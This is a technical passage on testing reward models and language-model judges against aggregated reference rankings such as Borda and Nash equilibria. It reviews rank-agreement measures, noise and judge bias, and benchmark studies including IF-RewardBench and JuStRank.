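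A larger limitation is that the method protects only groups that are labelled in the data. In public LMArena data, the only available label is language. If the English-speaking users consisted of the 60% and 40% factions in the first population above, the robust lottery would treat them as one group with mild preferences and would not protect the minority.

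## Using an aggregated ranking to test a reward model

A reward model's scores rank the responses to a prompt, so a developer can test the model by comparing that ranking with a reference ranking built from pairwise judgements. The result depends on both the reward model and the rule used to aggregate the judgements.

### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that the reward model did not see in training, and sample several responses to each.
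2. Have judges compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, in both orders if the judges are language models.
3. Build a preference matrix for each prompt and apply an aggregation rule to get the reference ranking.
4. Score each response with the reward model and sort the responses by score.
5. Measure how well the two rankings agree on each prompt.
6. Average the results over the prompts.

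Judging takes nearly all the computation. Five responses form 10 pairs, so three language-model judges that see each pair in both orders make 60 judgements per prompt, or 30,000 for 500 prompts. With eight responses per prompt, the total is 84,000. The reward model only has to score each response once.

The comparison has to stay within each prompt because training constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A correlation pooled across prompts would partly measure arbitrary offsets between them.

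The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled pairs, the share in which it scores the preferred response higher. A reference ranking can supply the labels for every pair of responses. If neither that ranking nor the reward model's has ties, Kendall's tau between them is 2 × accuracy − 1. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the reward model orders 75% of pairs the same way as the reference ranking.

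Testing against a reference ranking differs from testing on labelled pairs mainly in the labels. Labels from a reference ranking always fit a single order, even if the majorities form a cycle, and the label for one pair depends on judgements of other pairs. In the four-response example, a Borda reference puts B above A, although 60% of judgements between the two favour A. A test on labelled pairs would usually count that order as a mistake.

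Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether extra responses per prompt make a test more informative in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. They then optimised a language model against each reward model in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Finally, they measured how much of the possible improvement each optimised model missed.

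| Test score | Correlation with the loss, best-of-n | Correlation with the loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses per prompt | 0.665 | 0.686 |

Most of the gain came from the extra responses and little from using tau. The full gain is no larger than the spread reported for the two-response baseline (0.039 and 0.047). With a fixed annotation budget, the benefit of more responses faded quickly for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

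The choice of responses mattered at least as much as their number. The original pairs in RewardBench, an established test set with two responses per prompt, gave a correlation of 0.753 for best-of-n, higher than any five-response measure, and 0.610 for PPO. Pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted the best-of-n results, while pairs of good and middling responses worked better for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the language model further towards high-scoring responses. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include strong responses in the test. The experiment can't show which aggregation rule makes the best reference, because each "true standard" was a reward model and contained no cycles.

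*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids aggregation altogether. It records which of an instruction's requirements each response met, and ranks one response above another only if the first met every requirement that the second met and at least one more. These preferences can't form a cycle, but they leave many pairs unranked. An average instruction has about 7 responses and 22 possible pairs, of which 11 are ranked. The approach suits instructions with a checklist of requirements. If each of the twenty judges in the four-response example counted as a requirement, it would rank no pairs, because the judges aren't unanimous on any of them.

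### Measures of agreement

Kendall's tau needs an adjustment when a ranking has ties. The common version is tau-b:

tau-b = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered differently) ÷ √(pairs not tied in the first ranking × pairs not tied in the second)

A pair that is tied in either ranking adds nothing to the numerator. Without ties, tau-b equals Kendall's tau. A strict ranking can't reach a tau-b of 1 against a reference with ties, because the tied pairs still count in one of the two factors under the square root.

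Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, with tied responses sharing their average rank. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

for n responses. Squaring the differences means that one badly misplaced response lowers Spearman's correlation more than several small swaps.

These measures ignore the size of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer such measures to squared error because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response comes first, and because it's unclear that a true numerical reward exists if judges only compare responses. Their pairwise win-rate error is an average over random pairs of responses from the language model. A pair counts as 1 if the reward model orders it wrongly, and as ½ if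 the reward model or the true reward, but not both, ties it. Without ties, the error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, so tau is 1 minus twice the error.

Developers often keep only the top response, and then mistakes lower down don't matter. Three measures look only at that choice:

- **Agreement on the top item** is the share of prompts on which the reward model and the reference put the same response first. It treats a near-tie and a terrible choice as equally wrong.
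- **Borda regret** is the highest Borda score for the prompt minus the Borda score of the chosen response, so a near-tie costs little.
- **Exploitability** is the chosen response's largest margin of defeat, so the minimax winner has the lowest.

Sriraman and Block use a measure similar to Borda regret, comparing the chosen response's win rate against random samples from the language model with a better policy's win rate against the same samples. They prove that if the pairwise error is small, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is about as good as any method in their setting. But if n is too large, the search increasingly finds responses that the reward model overrates. A high average tau is therefore little protection if a developer picks the best of thousands of responses.

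### Scores for the four responses

Suppose a reward model ranks the four responses, from best to worst, as B, C, A, D. This is the Borda order, so tau against a Borda reference is 1. Sorting by equilibrium weight gives A, B, C, D. The reward model disagrees with this order on two of the six pairs (A with B and A with C), so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Sorting by equilibrium payoff ties A, B and C above D. The reward model agrees on the three pairs that involve D, and the other three are tied in the reference, so tau-b is 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. The Spearman correlations with the three references, in the same order, are 1, 0.40 and 0.77.

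The table compares this reward model with two others, which use the other two orders that agree with five of the six majorities, so all three have the same accuracy on the majority labels.

| Reward model's order | Tau, Borda | Tau, equilibrium weights | Tau-b, equilibrium payoffs | Borda regret | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.33 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
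| C, A, B, D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The highest tau-b that a strict ranking can reach against the equilibrium payoffs is 0.71, and every ranking that puts D last reaches it. For this prompt, comparing with the payoffs therefore tests only whether the reward model ranks D last.

The first reward model has no Borda regret, but its choice, B, loses to A in 60% of judgements. No other single response would do better on this prompt, although a maximal lottery would.

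### What each reference tests

Under the conditions given earlier, Bradley–Terry training already targets the Borda order, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also proves. Comparing a reward model with a Borda reference therefore tests how well the model meets its own training objective, which makes a perfect score less impressive than it looks.

The test is still useful for measuring how well the reward model estimated the order from limited, noisy data and how well it generalises to new prompts and responses. But it can't show whether average win rate was the right goal. A reward model could get a tau of 1 on every prompt and still choose responses like B, which is a problem if the developer wants to avoid responses that lose to another by a majority.

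An equilibrium reference tests the aggregation rule as well as the reward model. In the example, a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data and unconstrained scores would still get 0.33 against the weights. Different scores could produce the order A, B, C, D, but the training doesn't optimize for that order. By contrast, a reward model could match the payoffs exactly by giving A, B and C equal scores, although no scores can reproduce the cycle.

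This argument is an inference from the equivalence theorem, not an experimental finding, and it holds only when the theorem's conditions do. Responses may have faced different opponents in the training data than in the test. If judges mostly compared responses with A and B, training could lead to the order A, B, C, D, and a perfectly trained reward model would score only 0.33 against a Borda reference that counts all opponents equally. Shared parameters can also keep a reward model from reaching the Borda order, even with unlimited data. The argument doesn't apply to reward models trained on numerical ratings, or to language models that score responses without Bradley–Terry training.

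An evaluator can also score the Borda ranking of the test judgements against the equilibrium reference, to see how much of a low score comes from the aggregation rule. In the example, that ranking scores 0.33 against the weights, the same as the reward model, so training the model to match the Borda order more closely wouldn't raise its score. A reward model that scored well below 0.33 would have problems besides the aggregation rule.

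The choice between Borda and the Nash equilibrium as the reference matters less when both pick the same response. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that in 73.8% of samples of 64 responses, the response with the highest Borda score was also the Condorcet winner, so it received all the equilibrium weight. The two rules would probably agree more often with fewer responses.

The same paper compares a Bradley–Terry reward model with a pairwise preference model, using the same training data and underlying language model for both. Choosing from 128 responses with the preference model's equilibrium gave a win rate of 68.0%, which the paper describes as 4.0% higher than choosing by reward. This comparison changes both the kind of model and the aggregation rule. Applying Borda to the preference model's predictions would show how much of the gain comes from the equilibrium.

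### Scoring against an equilibrium directly

An evaluator can also compare a system's choices with the equilibrium without turning the equilibrium into a ranking. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) does this for NashEval, a method that takes a prompt and predicts a lottery over language models that could answer it. The paper doesn't test reward models, but its measures would work for any system that chooses among responses.

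Their main measure is exploitability. For each test prompt, they find the language model that beats the predicted lottery by the largest margin in the reference matrix, then average these margins over the prompts. They also measure the overlap of supports, where a lottery's support is the set of items to which it gives positive weight:

support F1 = 2 × (items in both supports) ÷ (items in the predicted support + items in the reference support)

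Support F1 ignores the probabilities in a lottery and compares only which responses it includes. In the four-response example, the equilibrium's support is A, B and C. A reward model that always picks B gets a support F1 of 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.50. A lottery that picks C 98% of the time, and A and B 1% each, gets a perfect 1, although B beats it by a margin of 0.39.

Support F1 also penalises errors on near-ties too heavily. If one of two items wins 51% of judgements, it takes all the equilibrium weight. A system that picks the other item gets a support F1 of 0, but its exploitability is only 0.02. Exploitability is the safer measure for most purposes. In training, Ma and colleagues add a penalty that makes the equilibrium weights change gradually instead of jumping.

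The experiment on language models used ten models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, which records how well each model did on each prompt. It included a complete preference matrix for 500 test prompts. When two models' RouterBench scores on a prompt differed, the model with the higher score was preferred. If both models failed, the pair counted as a tie. If both succeeded, three language models compared their responses in both orders.

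NashEval had an exploitability of 0.380, which means that the strongest opponent won 69% of comparisons on average, counting ties as half a win. A Bradley–Terry method that also reads the prompt and corrects for errors in estimating the missing comparisons had an exploitability of 0.395. Support F1 was 0.300 for NashEval and 0.274 for the Bradley–Terry method. These improvements are small, and neither method came close to the equilibrium on individual prompts.

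A simpler Bradley–Terry method, without the correction, beat NashEval head to head by 0.014, even though its exploitability was higher, at 0.401. These results are compatible because a lottery can beat one opponent and still be more vulnerable than that opponent to a third. According to the paper's text, NashEval won every such comparison, but the paper's table contradicts this.

The difference was clearer where disagreement was built into the data. In simulations with a single voter, whose preferences can't form a cycle, NashEval and the corrected Bradley–Terry method performed about equally well. With three or five voters, Bradley–Terry was more exploitable. In a test with simulated driving agents, where about a third of the matrices contained a cycle, exploitability was 0.066 for NashEval and 0.099 for the corrected Bradley–Terry method. This fits the argument that using an equilibrium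 as the reference tests the aggregation rule as well as the estimation.

### Noise in the reference

Errors in the reference lower the score of even a perfect reward model. If the reference puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order, a reward model that orders every pair correctly will get an average tau of 0.8, however many prompts the test includes. An evaluator can estimate this effect by splitting the judgements for each prompt in half, building a reference from each half and measuring how well the two agree. An evaluator can also compare the model's score with human performance. People reach a tau-b of 0.755 on *IF-RewardBench*, so an automated judge that scores 0.75 does about as well as a person.

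#### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap shows how much the average depends on the choice of prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval. Each drawn prompt must keep all its responses, because scores for responses to the same prompt are not independent.

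Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use such intervals in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, where they train language models to find comparisons that preference models get wrong. Of 1,600 comparisons from 800 prompts, 9.6% (95% interval 8.0% to 11.3%) were confirmed mistakes that their warning signal had also flagged. To decide which response was better, they asked a language model 11 times about each pair, in random order. Eleven verdicts may be too few for close pairs. If the judge prefers one response 60% of the time, a majority of 11 favours that response only 75% of the time.

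To test whether the reference ranking for a particular prompt is stable, the evaluator has to resample the judgements within that prompt and rebuild the ranking each time, since resampling prompts doesn't show this. If each judge compared several pairs, it's better to resample judges rather than individual judgements, because one person's verdicts are related.

In the four-response example with 20 independent judgements per pair, B would have the highest Borda score in more than 90% of samples, but the cycle would appear in only 63%. In the rest, at least one of the cycle's three majorities would reverse or become a tie. These changes make the equilibrium weights jump, which also makes bootstrap intervals for the weights less reliable.

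#### Why Borda references are less noisy

Formenti and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this difference in arguing that preference models can be easier to exploit than reward models. Suppose judges compare each pair of K responses n times, and the true share of judgements favouring i over j is ½ + r(i) − r(j), where r(i) is the score of response i. A preference model with no assumed structure has to estimate each share from the n judgements of that pair. A reward model can estimate r(i) from all K − 1 pairs that include i. In their example, it adds up i's observed shares, subtracts ½ for each opponent and divides by K, which gives a rescaled Borda score.

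They then bound the largest error over all pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

- √[ln(K(K − 1)/δ) ÷ (2n)] for the separate estimates
- √[2(K − 1) × ln(2K/δ) ÷ (nK²)] for the estimates from scores.

With 20 judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, going from 8 responses to 64 raises the first bound from 0.42 to 0.53 and lowers the second from 0.25 to 0.11. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows roughly as √K.

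The errors here follow the same pattern as the upper bounds, although a larger bound doesn't always mean a larger error. When all the shares are close to ½, the standard error of a separate estimate is √(K/2) times that of an estimate from scores, or 2 times with 8 responses and 5.7 times with 64.

Pooling's advantage depends on whether scores can describe the true shares. In the four-response example, the score-based estimate for A over B approaches 0.36 as judgements accumulate, although the true share is 0.60. For this pair, the separate estimate has the smaller mean squared error once each pair has three or more judgements. Pooling therefore helps most when there are many responses, few judgements and no strong cycles. An evaluator who wants to use an equilibrium reference should collect more judgements per pair, even if that means comparing fewer responses.

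#### Separate judges for training and testing

More judgements don't help if the judges share a bias with the reward model's training data. Suppose a language model that favours long answers labels both the training data and the test pairs. The reward model will learn to favour long answers and will score higher on the test for doing so. Ma and colleagues' test has this limitation, because the same three judges labelled the training prompts and the test prompts. The test measures how well each method predicts those judges' preferences on new prompts, and other judges might disagree with them.

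A partial solution is to test with different judges, preferably from developers whose models neither labelled the training data nor wrote the responses. A panel also seems better than a single judge, since Gao and colleagues found that rankings combined from several language models agreed with human rankings more closely than individual models' rankings did. But language models from different developers can share biases, so the evaluator should also have people judge a sample of the pairs, then check whether the reward model's score drops when human verdicts replace the panel's.

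## What tests of reward models and judges have found

No published study appears to score a reward model directly against a Borda or Nash ranking of the responses to one prompt. The closest work on single prompts either builds its reference without an aggregation rule or measures the quality of the response that a rule selects. Larger studies rank whole models and usually compare the result with a Bradley–Terry ranking of human votes. They provide little evidence about Nash equilibria, but they show how accurate reward models are and how far evaluators can trust a reference ranking.

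### Ranking responses to one prompt

*IF-RewardBench* is the most direct test of a reward model's ranking within a prompt. It ranks responses by the requirements they meet. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions and had a single language model write eight responses to each, so judges couldn't do well just by recognising a stronger model's style. Human annotators checked the responses against the requirements, and the researchers kept only the 71% of preferences that two annotators both confirmed. This left 9,145 preferences among 6,011 responses.

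The researchers tested eight dedicated reward models and 14 general language models. Without a checklist, the general models compared every pair of responses, and the researchers used Elo ratings to turn the verdicts into a ranking. With a checklist, the general models marked which requirements each response met, and responses that met more requirements ranked higher.

| Judge | Tau-b without a checklist | Tau-b with a checklist |
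|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | not reported | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (best reward model) | 0.133 | not applicable |
| M-Prometheus-14B (worst reward model) | 0.020 | not applicable |

The best reward model put only 57–59% of the ranked pairs in the right order, depending on whether the calculation counts unranked pairs as ties. Guessing at random would get 50%. People had a checklist and reward models didn't, so the human score isn't a fair target for reward models. But Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini also had no checklist and did far better, so the task can be done without one. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

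Part of the problem may be that these reward models learned a different goal, since a model trained on general preferences may favour a well-written response that misses a requirement. The annotators removed pairs in which the lower-ranked response was better in other respects, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny and equilibrium payoffs would all preserve every preference in the benchmark if each requirement counted as a judge. The margin between two responses would then be the difference in the number of requirements they meet, divided by the total number of requirements, and such margins can't form a cycle.

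The aggregation rule could matter for the general language models, because Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Ranking responses by their number of wins would remove that dependence. Taking the majority of seven verdicts on each pair raised GLM-4.6's tau-b without a checklist only from 0.270 to 0.304, so most of its errors were probably systematic rather than random.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether scores on their benchmark, *IF-RewardBench*, predict how well judges select responses. They had 15 judges choose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, then counted how many requirements the chosen responses met. Judges' scores on *IF-RewardBench* predicted the quality of these choices better than their scores on earlier benchmarks did. This is some evidence that ranking several responses to the same prompt is a useful test for a developer who wants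 to select the best one.

A correlation pooled over prompts is much less informative. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference but captured only 21% of the possible gain from choosing the best of four responses. A judge could, for example, give every response to an easy prompt 9 points and every response to a hard prompt 5. Its scores could correlate well with quality overall, but they would be useless for choosing between responses to the same prompt.

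### Selecting a response with Borda or Nash

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* measures the quality of the selected response, not of a ranking. A language model compared each method's response with the one that people had preferred in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. In the test with 128 responses described above, the equilibrium won 68.0% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward model's top choice won 64.0%, and a random response won 47.0%.

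Another experiment in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* applies both Borda and Nash to the predictions of a single preference model, which helps show how much of the 4-point advantage comes from the equilibrium. It used 64 responses per prompt and 100 prompts from each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Random response | Borda winner | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
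| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

On HelpSteer2, the equilibrium gained only 0.9 points over Borda. The two experiments used different preference models and different numbers of responses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the 4 points seem to have come from using a pairwise model, or from chance, rather than from the equilibrium. With only 100 prompts per dataset, even the 3.1-point gap on UltraFeedback may be noise.

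The two rules selected the same response in 73.8% of the samples checked, so we should expect small gaps between them. If that share held for all three datasets, the whole difference would come from the remaining quarter of cases, where the equilibrium's advantage would be about 3 to 12 points.

The researchers argue that this agreement is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, because Borda has no guarantee when there is no Condorcet winner. They are right, but their experiments don't measure the benefit of the guarantee. A maximal lottery is hard for the other candidate responses to beat, whereas the experiments compared the selected responses only with reference answers from the dataset. A better test would compare the selected responses with the other 63 candidates, using a different judge from the one that selected them.

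Their theory also shows why a preference model needs to be very accurate for this purpose. Suppose there are ten equally likely responses, and the model predicts that response 1 beats each of the others with a share of 0.535 and that the others tie with one another. The model is right about every pair except that response 2 actually beats response 1 with a share of 0.535. The root-mean-square error over random pairs is only 0.01, but the equilibrium computed from the model's predictions puts all its weight on response 1, which loses to response 2 by a margin of 0.07.

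More generally, the researchers prove that, with enough samples, the exploitability of their method is at most 3 × ε × C, where ε is the root-mean-square error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. This bound is 0.30 in the example. They also prove that in the worst case, any method has an error that grows in proportion to ε × C. For reward models, the comparable bound grows only with the square root of a similar quantity. A preference model can therefore be accurate on average but have a poor equilibrium, especially when the language model rarely writes its best responses.

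### Ranking whole models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of how well reward models and language-model judges rank other models. Eight reward models and ten language models scored every response from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Each language model used four prompt formats. In one format, it compared the response with an answer from an old version of GPT-4. The reference was a Bradley–Terry ranking from about 300,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, and it covered 59 of the systems.

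The best combination of judge, format and aggregation rule had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it ordered about 91% of pairs the same way. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82, about as high as the best of the much larger language models.

This is compatible with the poor results on *IF-RewardBench* because the tasks are very different. Averaging over 500 prompts can make a weak judge reliable at comparing systems. If a judge favours the better system's response on 55% of prompts and its errors are independent, it will put that system ahead about 99% of the time. The systems in *JuStRank* also varied widely in quality, whereas each set of responses in *IF-RewardBench* came from a single language model.

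Gera and colleagues compared four aggregation rules. The mean and median use the judge's numerical scores. The win rate and Bradley–Terry use only which system's response scored higher on each prompt, so they are closest to the rules discussed here. The table shows tau with the human ranking for four of the reward models.

| Reward model | Mean | Median | Win rate | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
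| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.780 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

Win rate and Bradley–Terry gave almost identical results, as expected from the equivalence theorem when every pair of systems has the same number of comparisons. The remaining differences of two or three pairs out of 1,711 probably come from the fitting software. The choice between mean score and win rate mattered more. ArmoRM ranked second of the four by mean score and last by win rate, a difference of about 33 pairs.

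In a statistical test on the language-model judges, the choice of judge accounted for 81% of the variation in tau that the other factors left unexplained, the prompt format for 51%, and the aggregation rule for 2%, which was not significant. The researchers didn't try Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny or an equilibrium, so this shows only that four fairly similar rules gave similar results.

Some of the errors these tests found would affect certain rules more than others. Many judges were more decisive than people. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. If a judge exaggerates every margin but keeps the margins in the same order, Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs return the same ranking as they would from people's preferences. Borda, Kemeny and the equilibrium may not, because they add up or average the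 margins.

No aggregation rule can correct a judge's bias towards a particular system. Most of the judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. These biases don't create cycles or other inconsistencies that would reveal them, so an evaluator can find them only by comparing the results with human votes.

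### Whether rankings predict training results

Developers usually want a reward model for training, and ranking existing systems well doesn't guarantee that it will train a new one well. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They first measured how well reward models predicted 16,038 human votes between responses from 20 language models. They also had each reward model rank the 20 models and used Kendall's tau to compare its ranking with the human one.

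They then used nine of the reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred one, and the response at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They trained the copies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes between the nine trained models and three untrained ones, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes.

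A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes best predicted how well the model trained with it performed. The tau between model rankings had almost no correlation with that performance. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with it.

Tau might fail here because a reward model in training has to choose between responses from the same language model, so the ability to rank 20 systems is of little use. Judges with similar accuracy can also have very different taus. Among the language-model judges that Frick and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the AlpacaEval prompt agreed with 65.3% of individual votes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the Arena-Hard prompt agreed with 65.7%. Their taus were 0.72 and 0.91, which means that Claude 3.5 Sonnet put about 18 more of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order.

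Frick and colleagues calculated tau only for rankings of whole models, so their result doesn't count against using tau within a prompt, as *IF-RewardBench* does. Accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt is much closer to a within-prompt tau than to one across models.

The small number of reward models also limits the evidence. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the training results, but with nine reward models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.95. A true correlation of zero could produce observed correlations between about −0.66 and 0.66. They also examined many combinations of measures and types of prompt, so the best combinations may look better than they are. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which used deliberately corrupted reward models, found that RewardBench predicted best-of-n results well. Benchmarks may be able to separate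 bad reward models from good ones but not the best ones from each other.

The trained models were close in quality, with scores from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, which had 1178, although the intervals overlapped. All pairs in the arena received about the same number of votes, roughly 190, so a Borda ranking would have been nearly the same as the Bradley–Terry one. An equilibrium would have been much less reliable, because the standard error of each vote share, about 0.036, was larger than the expected lead in most contests. Several majorities could easily have been wrong.

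### How the choice of opponent affects the reference

Many benchmarks, like AlpacaEval, compare each model only with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much information this loses. Five language-model judges compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, making 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to all the comparisons. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, once for each possible anchor.

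With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the tau between the anchor-based and full rankings ranged from 0.818 to 0.957. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, which changed the order of 21 of the 231 pairs. The best was Gemma 3 27B, from the middle of the ranking, which changed the order of 5. Very weak models were also poor anchors.

An anchor model that nearly always wins, or nearly always loses, doesn't separate the models compared with it. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. On average, comparisons with o3 gave different verdicts for two models on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

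Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs to tell two models apart. Suppose one model does better than the other on 55% of the prompts where their results against the anchor differ. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this. With o3 as the anchor, that means 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

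Changing the aggregation rule wouldn't solve this problem. If every model is compared only with the anchor, win rate and Bradley–Terry rank the other models in the same order. Those models are never compared with each other, so no rule can find a cycle among them, and computing a Nash equilibrium would require the missing margins.

The anchor-based rankings agreed much less with the human ranking on the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, with taus from 0.324 to 0.581 and an average of 0.480. Even Gemma 3 27B, which reproduced the full ranking almost exactly, reached only 0.514. Making all the comparisons would therefore probably do little to bring this judge's ranking closer to the human one.

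These taus are far below the best ones in *JuStRank*, but that doesn't show that judges have become worse. The 22 models were closer in quality than the 63 systems in *JuStRank*, so there were more close pairs to get wrong. The leaderboard also covers votes on a different mix of prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### How the choice of judge affects the reference

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided the second problem by having language models judge the same responses as the human voters. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes comparing nine models, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Five judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. Han and Kim fitted Bradley–Terry rankings to the human votes and to each judge's verdicts.

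The human votes showed a statistically significant preference in 23 pairs of models. The last two columns show in how many of these pairs the judge also had a significant preference, and how many of those preferences matched the human one.

| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Significant conclusions | Matching the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
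| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.778 | 21 | 20 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 before collecting the main results, but it was 0.667. The best judges ordered 2 of the 36 pairs differently from the human ranking, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. The two larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the smaller one did. Their verdicts weren't necessarily worse, because Arena voters can be wrong or care about different things.

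Nine models are too few for precise conclusions. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same overall accuracy as the real ones but with randomly placed errors, and every observed tau fell within the range these simulations produced. So the tau values alone can't show whether a judge has a systematic bias.

The sample-size results provide better evidence of bias. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes often needed a larger sample. Even with the largest samples tested, at most 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On many of these pairs, the judge's majority either opposed the human preference or was very narrow. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite also favoured models from their own developers more than human voters did.

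A different aggregation rule would probably not help with a judge like Luna. Half of Luna's significant majorities were wrong, and Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny would all start from those majorities. Computing an equilibrium would also be difficult because three pairs had no comparisons.

A common safeguard is to accept a conclusion only if judges from two developers agree on it. Han and Kim found that this made conclusions more accurate on average, but only because it filtered out Luna's mistakes. When Luna was one of the two judges, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the rule left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree did not change the results.

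Judges also tend to disagree with voters on the same items as each other. In 15.8% of the battles where none of Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna declared a tie, all three chose the response that the voter had rejected, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This could reflect a bias the judges share or individual votes that were careless or unusual, and a single vote per battle isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

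An evaluator building a reference ranking from language-model verdicts needs a sample of human votes to choose the judges, because the evaluator can't tell from two judges' agreement whether both are reliable or one is poor.
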